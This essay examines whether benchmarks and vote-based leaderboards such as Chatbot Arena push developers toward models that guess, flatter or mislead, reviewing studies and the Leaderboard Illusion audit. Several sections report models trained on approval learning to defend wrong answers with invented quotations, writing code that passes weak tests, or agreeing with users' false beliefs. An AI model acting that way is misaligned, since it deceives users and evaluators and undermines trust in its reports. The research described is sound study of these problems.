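Kalai and colleagues trace some of models' factual errors to pretraining, so leaderboards cannot explain why models make up facts in the first place. They prove that, roughly, a pretrained model produces false statements at least twice as often as it would misclassify statements when used to sort valid ones from false ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The result applies only to models fresh from pretraining, and later training can teach a model to abstain. Leaderboards can therefore be responsible only for errors that later training could have removed but did not.

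In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested whether the scoring rule used in that later training affects guessing. They trained copies of a small open model on logic puzzles, varying little except the penalty for a wrong answer. The copy trained without a penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything.

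A larger model showed the same pattern on competition mathematics, though less sharply. With a penalty of 1 in training, its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.25%, while its correct answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. On an accuracy leaderboard, the version with nearly twice as many errors would still rank higher. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems.

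These experiments are good evidence that training models with right-or-wrong scoring leads them to guess, but they don't show that leaderboards are the reason developers train this way. Developers might well do the same without leaderboards, because a program can automatically check a mathematical answer or run code, and marking the result right or wrong is the easiest way to turn that check into a reward.

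Telling a trained model about a penalty for wrong answers has a much weaker effect than training it with one. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while their error rates stayed above 10%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, likewise found almost no change as the stated penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. They also asked the models how confident they were and discarded any answer whose stated confidence fell below a threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, under penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information that it had not used when deciding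 whether to answer.

These results are more pessimistic than those of Kalai and colleagues, whose four models did abstain more as the stakes rose. The type of question may explain some of the difference, and the wording of the prompt may matter even more. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave the rubric from the *Nature* paper to 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. A model that abstains often may just be reacting to the word "abstain", so an open-rubric test needs to check whether its choices follow the stated odds. Moon tested no models with more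 than 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

Models do take their own uncertainty into account to some extent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would abstain about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as the difficulty of the question. A model may acquire its own threshold during training, which a sentence in the prompt shifts only slightly; this would reconcile the findings. Training with a fixed penalty would move that threshold but leave the model with a single level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train one model to follow whatever target the prompt sets. If methods like this work widely, developers who wanted to could raise open-rubric scores by making their models better at weighing risks.

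### Do companies respond to the incentive?

Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise for scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. OpenAI says more directly that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers "to build models that guess rather than hold back". This statement deserves some weight because it comes from inside a leading developer, but neither publication describes a company giving up a more honest model to protect its rank.

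Their own example is evidence against this. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and published the error rates that made the newer model look better. A company can evidently accept a slightly lower score on one benchmark in return for far fewer errors. It might be less willing to do so on a test that decided its place on a prominent leaderboard, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would.

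Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint, and the company has an interest in the explanation. Blaming shared scoreboards draws attention away from the rewards each developer chooses for its own training. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Its interest is no reason to doubt the derivation or the benchmark rules, which anyone can check, and the researchers have released the code for their experiment. The interest matters more for the claim about what drives developers, which rests largely on the company's word.

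Developers may also have commercial reasons to prefer models that guess. Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* reports an objection from the researcher Wei Xing, who estimated that OpenAI's approach could make a chatbot begin its reply with "I don't know" about a third of the time. Xing expects that users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave. Erik Velldal, a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo, would rather have a model admit ignorance than give a wrong answer, but agreed that an overcautious one would be little use. If Xing is right, changing the benchmarks would remove one reason to build models that guess, but the stronger commercial reason would remain.

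Velldal also doubted that the proposal would work for long, open-ended tasks such as essays and research summaries. A summary may contain forty claims, two of them false, and a good writer would qualify or drop the doubtful ones without refusing the whole job. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three grades leave out this sort of hedging.

They also acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A developer could therefore train a model to obey open rubrics and leave its everyday answers unchanged. GPT-5-mini's error rate changed by 56 percentage points when the prompt told it to guess, so good behaviour under one set of instructions is weak evidence of good behaviour under another. To measure what ordinary users get, a benchmark would also need to include some questions with no stated rule and penalise wrong answers anyway.

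## Experiments on training models to win votes

On a vote-based leaderboard, an error can lower a model's score only if the voter notices it, whereas a benchmark can deduct points for a wrong answer. Several research teams have trained or instructed models to win people's approval and examined how this affected their accuracy.

### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most closely resembles Arena. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of post-training that rewards replies people prefer. The reward comes from a second model, the reward model, which learns from recorded votes to predict which of two answers people will choose. In one version of the experiment, the votes came from Chatbot Arena.

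The trained model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The model was rewarded in this task if the program passed the two simplest available tests, because students tended to check programs in much the same way.

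| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases, but the models had become better at defending mistakes. One reply supported its answer with an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator gave those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The faulty programs became harder to read but passed the tests the students wrote.

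Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the reward caused the problem, not the training method. The models were small and are now old, and three minutes is very little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Arena voters choose their own questions and may know more about the subject than the study's evaluators, although nobody pays them to be right.

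### Simulated customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini but with different life stories, chose between them. The model then trained on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the model throughout to stay faithful to the facts.

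The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, minus 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Messages with deceptive or unsupported content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
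| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

For sales, GPT-4o judged whether a pitch was likely to count as an unfair or deceptive practice. For the other two tasks, it checked only for figures that did not appear in the source material. A post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80 counted as disinformation, but an invented endorsement without a number would not have.

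The paper's headline figures are relative increases from low starting points, which makes them sound more dramatic. They are a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first two pairs also combine results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3% in sales had only 5.7% more deceptive pitches. The 14% rise, from Llama's other run, amounts to about three extra pitches per thousand, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. On the social media task, Qwen's invented figures nearly tripled, while Llama's fell. Both changes are much too large to be noise of that kind, and Llama's result shows that a model can win more approval while inventing less.

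The simulated audience is a serious limitation. Its life stories came from a collection of fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, with details such as age, sex, education and income, training still increased the models' approval by at least as much on average. Deceptive sales pitches still rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

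El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated win rate. So the gain in approval carried over to people, at least for one model and one task. It is less clear whether people would have rewarded the false claims. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

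Both models are far smaller than a leading chatbot, but larger models can also learn to persuade. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 76,977 people and 19 models in which post-training and prompting raised political persuasiveness far more than model size did.

### Do people prefer flattery?

A model can also win approval by agreeing with users and praising them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When offered a choice, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with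 a third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured both accuracy and approval for versions of GPT-5.4-mini given different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the standard version ended up right on 59.6% of questions. A version told to put accuracy before agreement was right on 81.9%, and one told to agree with the user on 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the standard version.

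The most agreeable version did no better than the standard one, which already agreed with users much of the time. A developer might therefore gain little approval by adding flattery to a current model, but lose some by removing it. The study doesn't show that people prefer false answers, because the conversations were about matters of opinion. The accurate version's instructions also encouraged it to point out problems in the user's reasoning, so people may have disliked its manner more than the disagreement.

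Even a slight preference for agreement can grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result: ideal preference training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model has only two possible replies, one agreeing and one correcting. The odds of agreement then become

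new odds = old odds × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

Suppose an untrained model agrees with a user's mistaken claim 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply to a correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41. Training raises agreement to 27% if β is 1 and to 65% if β is 5. If 60% of raters prefer the correction instead, agreement falls to 14% if β is 1 and to 3% if β is 5. The same training can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on which reply raters prefer.

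Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistaken belief over replies that correct it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions and had the models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

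Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the lean towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. Arena works this way, but they did not test the conjecture. Arena voters may also be less swayed by politeness than other raters. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that their votes, unlike those in two other collections of human preferences, did not appear to favour polite replies, but this does not show whether they favour agreement.

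### Removing style from the ratings

Arena's operators have tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a method called style control in August 2024. It adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − gz))

As before, a and b are the models' strengths. The new term multiplies z, the difference in style between their answers, by g, the weight that voters give to it. For length,

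z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives a z of 0.33. The same 20-token gap gives only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, where readers would barely notice it. Three more terms cover headings, bold text and lists. Arena estimates the weights on all four terms together with the models' strengths, then ranks the models by strength with style held equal.

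Length mattered most. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, gave length a weight of 0.24 and each formatting feature 0.03 or less. At a weight of 0.24, one extra unit of length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. This equals 41 points on Arena's scale, more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

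With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. The shifts were larger in *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which applied a similar correction to 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting alone moved mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th and mistral-small-2603 from 9th to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

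The corrected rankings may not be better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their corrected ranking with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that it measured capability more accurately than the raw ranking. Longer answers are sometimes more complete, so correcting for length can remove credit for quality as well as for padding. Li and colleagues make the same point about step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer longer and more likely to be right.

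Style control also can't correct for features that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues added emoji and tone after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the extended correction lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7. But it has no term for unjustified confidence, agreement with a false belief or invented evidence. If these win votes, they still raise the model's estimated strength as if they were improvements in substance.

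### What votes get right

Arena's defenders can reply that votes carry a good deal of real information. For the platform's founding paper, graduate students fact-checked a sample of answers and picked their own winners. Arena voters agreed with the students on 72–83% of comparisons, not far below the 79–90% agreement between two students. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) still cites the founding paper as showing that votes match expert judgement. However, the comparisons set GPT-4 Turbo against much weaker models, which made the winner easier to spot. The founding paper attributes the remaining disagreement between voters and students mostly to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

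A much larger analysis also supports the defenders. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) studied 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using a language model to score every answer for accuracy. Accuracy was the attribute that voters valued most, although users differed widely in how much they cared about it. The statistical method assumed that voters never prefer a less accurate answer when all else is equal, so it could measure how much they value accuracy but could not have detected a preference for errors. The scoring model may also have missed some of the same plausible mistakes as the voters.

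*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) scored answers by the relevant facts they contained. When both the vote and the fact score produced a winner, they matched in 1,862 cases and differed in 817, an agreement rate of about 70%. That is well above chance, but a model could still win many votes in other ways.

Voters are worse at judging details that take effort to check. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on models that can search the web, found that voters favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as citations that supported the claim, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers voting on scientific questions preferred citations that supported the text, and length swayed them less than it did Arena voters. Expertise seems to help, but most people lack it when they ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

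People can sometimes tell true answers from false ones even without expertise. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants arguing for a true answer persuaded participants 81% of the time, compared with 48% for a false one. These participants never learned whether they had been right. When the experiment did provide feedback, reliance on unhelpful written hints fell from 29% to 4%. Arena doesn't tell voters whether the answers they chose were true, so they have little chance to learn from being misled.

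### Approval without a leaderboard

The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows most directly that rewarding models for approval can make them less honest, but none of these studies examined a company's internal practices. Wen and colleagues write that companies use Arena ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models, but give no example of a company that trained on them. OpenAI was already training models on human comparisons in 2022, the year before Chatbot Arena opened. Developers can also collect ratings from their own users, and they want those users to come back. An overly flattering model, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, could therefore come from a company that paid no attention to Arena. To blame the leaderboard, researchers would need evidence that a developer trained on Arena votes, or chose between versions of a model by their Arena scores,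 and released a less honest model as a result.

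## An audit of Chatbot Arena and the operator's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published on 29 April 2025, is the most detailed study of how developers have used Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues assembled records of about 2 million votes and the leaderboard's history for 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They argue that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies, which could test many versions of their models in private and collect far more of the voters' questions than anyone else.

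The lead authors work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, and The Logic counted eight of the 13 authors at the company or its research arm, Cohere Labs. The audit began with a complaint in 2024, when Cohere's team noticed that voters were seeing its Aya Expanse model less often than models from larger companies. The team asked the operator about it that November and learned during the discussions that some providers were testing several unreleased versions at once. Arena has its own interest in the dispute because it relies on large developers to supply their models. Both sides published enough figures for outsiders to check their claims against each other.

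### Counting unreleased models

Arena removes votes on private variants before it publishes its data, so the team had to look for them on the live site. Between January and March 2025, a script opened about 150 comparisons a day, 5,864 in all, and asked both models "Who are you?" Arena discards votes on conversations in which a model names itself, so the question should not have affected the rankings. As a further precaution, the script then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. When an unknown model kept naming the same maker, the team attributed it to that company.

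The auditors found 27 Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's launch, and 16 more on a separate board for models that can read images. Google had ten variants and Amazon seven. They found none from academic laboratories and could not identify the developers of 14 others.

Models' answers about who built them are unreliable. Several variants whose answers identified them as ChatGPT or a Google model were Arena's own experiments, and two from Nvidia were identified this way as Llama models because Nvidia had built them on Meta's Llama models. The evidence is also stronger for some variants than for others. Answers from "kronus" named Meta 73 times, while those from seven other variants attributed to Meta did so between one and four times each. Without those seven, Meta would still have 20 variants, twice Google's total.

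LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of the paper's figures, but not its figure for Meta's private testing. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the operator confirmed that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4, as it had helped many other providers. So Meta certainly tested in private, probably on about the scale the audit reports.

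The two sides disagree about whether all providers had the same opportunity to test models privately. Arena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The audit's own counts support Arena's claim that Cohere tested more models than OpenAI. Singh and colleagues name OpenAI among the main beneficiaries of private testing, but they found only three OpenAI variants, compared with six from Cohere, which they say they entered for their own experiments.

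However, Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not. Cohere had been submitting models for months before it learned that this was allowed. Private testing was open to developers who knew to ask for it, and a few large companies used it most.

### Why the best of several tests is too high

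Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, and each test is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A developer that enters the model once will get 1,200 on average. If it enters two identical copies and keeps the better score, it gets 1,190 only when both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it gets 1,210. Its average rises to 1,205, and with five copies it would be about 1,209, although the model has not changed.

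Singh and colleagues prove that this happens whenever scores vary at all. If F(x) is the probability that one test scores x or less, the probability that all N independent tests do is F(x)^N, which is smaller. Adding up the difference over every possible score gives the average gain from keeping the best:

average gain = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

The gain therefore depends on how much the scores vary. Among evenly matched models, the standard error of an Arena rating, which is the typical size of its error, is about

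347 / √(number of votes)

After 3,000 votes this comes to 6.3 points. Versions of a model can also differ in how much voters like them, which adds to the spread. The table shows the average gain over a single entry after 3,000 votes per version, assuming that both kinds of variation follow a bell curve. For the differing versions, the assumed standard deviation of true strength is 20 points, an illustrative figure from Singh and colleagues.

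| Variants tested | Gain from identical copies | Gain from differing versions | Part due to real strength | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The two sides' estimates of the gain from testing identical copies of a model hardly differ. Arena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 copies and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimated 17.7 points, but their formula gives an upper limit, and the exact average is 14.

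The argument was mostly about a much larger number, a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants. The first version of the paper reported this figure, and The Decoder repeated it. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator objected that the simulation involved no votes. It drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that width determined the result. The researchers then redid the simulation with artificial votes and Arena's rating method.

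The corrected gain is about 50 points for 20 variants of differing strength. This figure assumes that the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of about 26. The revised paper gives the corrected figure in its main text and appendix, but a summary box still has the old one. When Singh and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, their abstract gave no simulated gain.

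*Feedback on Figure 7* makes a better point about what makes up the gain. If voters really do prefer one version, finding it is "part of a benchmark's job", and only the part of the gain due to luck is an error. In the table, luck accounts for less than a tenth of the gain from differing versions. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias and stress that it never vanishes, however many votes are cast. But the gain that remains after many votes reflects a real difference in what voters prefer, so calling it inflation is misleading.

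Arena has also been inconsistent about this. According to The Decoder, Arena first objected that the simulation was unrealistic because it treated all variants as equally strong. Arena's own estimate of 11 points makes the same assumption.

Even the real part of the gain can make a comparison unfair. In another of the audit's simulations, a developer with a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger rival by testing several versions while the rival enters only one. Strength here also means only appeal to Arena's voters, and the experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that a model can gain approval without becoming more accurate. If Arena is right about the source of the gain, private testing does little to inflate scores but could strongly influence which version of a model the public gets.

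The part of a rating that is due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a rating starts with n votes from the testing period and then collects m new ones, about n / (n + m) of that part remains. A rating that was 14 points too high after 3,000 test votes would be about 3.5 points too high after 9,000 more.

That is little help on launch day, when the ranking gets the most attention. At the time of the audit, Arena published a pre-tested model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A launch score could therefore be based entirely on votes that the developer had already used to choose the version. With 2,000 votes each, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 16 points too high on average, enough to gain several places in a crowded part of the leaderboard.

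Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this ignored the main point, which was that a company can test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest. He wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of versions tested and the scores of those that were dropped. His objection still holds against the initial response, but Arena partly accepted it in its longer reply, which promised a warning label like the one it introduced in September 2025.

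### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B on Arena without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies finished 17 points apart, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The researchers stopped at two copies because they did not want to use up more of the voters' time.

Arena objected that the paper had left out the margins of error, which overlap, and that the result was ordinary statistical noise. The revised paper includes the margins. Their overlap does not refute the paper's criticism, because both sides agree that the gap was due to chance, and a developer exploits chance by keeping the higher score.

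The two versions of Aya Vision 32B finished 38 points apart, with a margin of 25 to 29 points for the higher score and 18 to 23 for the lower. These margins also overlap, but two scores can differ even when their margins overlap. Combining the margins in the usual way gives a margin of about 34 points for the gap, so voters probably did prefer one version. A single pair is weak evidence of how much candidate versions usually differ, and the gain from private testing depends heavily on that difference.

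### Who received the votes and the questions

A developer whose model appears more often gets a more precise rating and sees more of the questions that voters ask. The audit team measured how often a model appeared by its share of a day's comparisons. On 31 January 2025, a private Google variant called "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 comparisons the team sampled, or 34%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also reached 34% on 28 February, just after its release. Reka, a small start-up, peaked at 3.3%, or five of 151 comparisons.

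These peaks exaggerate the usual difference. Each is the highest of many daily figures from small samples, so it is subject to the same selection effect that the audit criticises in Arena's scores. Google also had many more chances of a high reading, because the sample included about 25 of its models and one of Reka's. Still, a tenfold gap is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

Arena does not deny the gap. It replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this makes the site better for its users, and that the leading companies have several of the best models. Singh and colleagues answer that this conflicts with Arena's earlier statements. In a December 2024 policy, Arena committed to a consistent sampling rate, and the platform's founding paper proposed showing the pairs whose results were most uncertain. Arena did treat models unequally, and the remaining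 disagreement is over whether improving the site for users justifies this.

The audit estimates that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but often under restrictive licences, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open licences received 8.8%. Arena objected to the last figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how each side defined "open", since the audit's two categories add up to 38.5%.

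Companies that host their own models see every question Arena sends those models. Developers whose models are hosted by someone else may have to ask Arena for the data, and can then get only 20% of it. Developers can also collect more questions by running more private variants. Cohere collected more than three times as many when it went from one variant to three.

Old questions help developers prepare for Arena because people repeat them. In Cohere's logs, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January, or 9% counting close copies. Developers can also learn from the rest of the month's questions which subjects and languages to prepare for. This weakens a common argument for Arena over a fixed benchmark, that nobody can study for it in advance.

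Singh and colleagues' remaining complaint is that Arena retired models without saying so. They counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in March and April 2025, while Arena officially listed 47 as retired. They call all 205 "silently deprecated", but that must be too many, because 205 and 47 add up to more than the 243 models on the board. The paper's percentages by licence type suggest that the 205 include the officially retired models, and that roughly 165 disappeared without notice. Arena did not contest the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

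Retirement affects the scores because Arena's questions change. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model retired early keeps a rating earned mostly on English questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranks of all four. The researchers made up the win rates, and had one model beat another 90% of the time on one task but 20% on the other. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted Arena's.

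### What training on Arena data gained

Singh and colleagues' training experiment gives some idea of how useful the data was. They trained three copies of a Cohere base model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training data. For each of the 500 questions in ArenaHard, GPT-4o picked the better answer between each copy's and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. The team also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

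| Share of Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's 112% gain is the relative increase from the first win rate to the last. With 500 questions, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a lucky choice of questions cannot explain the rise. Most of the gain came from the first 30%. The team trained each copy only once, without tuning, and suggests that a large company with more data could do better.

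Arena replied that the experiment is not evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena's own team published ArenaHard, and that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was measured across models that differ in many ways, and many are stronger overall than others. It does not show that training on Arena data would improve a model's results with human voters as much as it did with GPT-4o, the judge in the experiment.

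If voters agreed with GPT-4o, the improvement would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, roughly six times the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. An effect that large would need a test with real voters, and nobody has reported one, so the gain on Arena remains a guess. The gain on ArenaHard is well supported, and the conference abstract now attributes the 112% to ArenaHard by name, where the earlier abstract referred to "the arena distribution".

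Singh and colleagues also conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the benefit was specific to Arena, a sign of overfitting. MMLU is a poor test of this because it measures factual knowledge, which a short round of post-training can hardly add. A model might get much better at helping people without improving its MMLU score. To show that the gain was narrow, the researchers would have needed to test the model on open-ended questions from people who do not use Arena. The experiment did not measure whether the answers became less truthful, either.

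### What developers did with the opportunity

The audit shows that large developers could select versions by Arena score and had a great deal of Arena data to train on. It provides much less evidence of what they then did. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of other companies' private variants, so they cannot say how many points selection added to any published rating. Score inflation is still the best supported of the four effects of leaderboards, because it follows from arithmetic whenever a developer keeps its highest result. It is also the least harmful, since it is usually small and fades as votes come in.

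It would matter more to users if Arena changed which version a company released. As indirect evidence, Singh and colleagues point to how quickly the leader changed in November 2024. A Gemini model from Google took first place on the 14th, a new version of ChatGPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. They doubt that one company could top the leaderboard twice in a week without testing several versions at once. Google probably was testing several, but that doesn't show that it released the one with the highest Arena score, or that it would have released a different one without Arena. There is more direct evidence of a mismatch for Llama 4, because the version Meta had ranked on Arena was not the one it released to the public.

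The paper says that providers are likely making active use of Arena data, given how much a high rank is worth. This is a reasonable inference from motive and opportunity, since the data is free and a developer can use it without training on it directly, for instance to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in the training data. But the only company the paper names as having trained on Arena conversations is Cohere, which did so for the experiment.

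The audit provides the least evidence about developers' priorities. Preparing 43 variants takes staff and computing time, so Meta evidently cared what Arena's voters would think of Llama 4. But the sample covers only the three months before Meta's biggest launch of the year, when any company would be testing heavily. Researchers would need evidence from inside the company to find out whether this testing took staff or computing time away from other work, such as making the model more honest.

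## Whether gains on fixed benchmarks carry over to fresh tests

Arena's visitors write new questions every day, but the questions in a fixed benchmark stay the same for years, and many of them are public. A high score on a mathematics benchmark may therefore mean that a model is good at mathematics or that it has seen the problems before. To find out which, researchers write new questions of the same kind and test the same models on both sets. A model that does much worse on the new set has overfitted, meaning it has learned features of the old questions that don't help with others.

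A fresh test may be harder than the original benchmark, which lowers every score, so the clearest sign of overfitting is that some models' scores fall much further than others. Chance alone can also shift the score of a model that gets 80% right by about 3 points between two equally hard sets of 1,200 questions.

### Two early replications

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that a program must sort into 1,000 categories. By 2019, researchers had competed on its test photographs for most of a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new photographs was 11–14% lower for ImageNet and 3–15% lower for CIFAR-10, a smaller test of the same type.

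The models nevertheless stayed in nearly the same order. A model that was one point better on the old photographs was typically more than one point better on the new ones, whereas overfitting would have made the highest scorers fall furthest. The drop disappeared when the team kept only the new photographs that human annotators agreed on most easily, so the new set was probably just a little harder.

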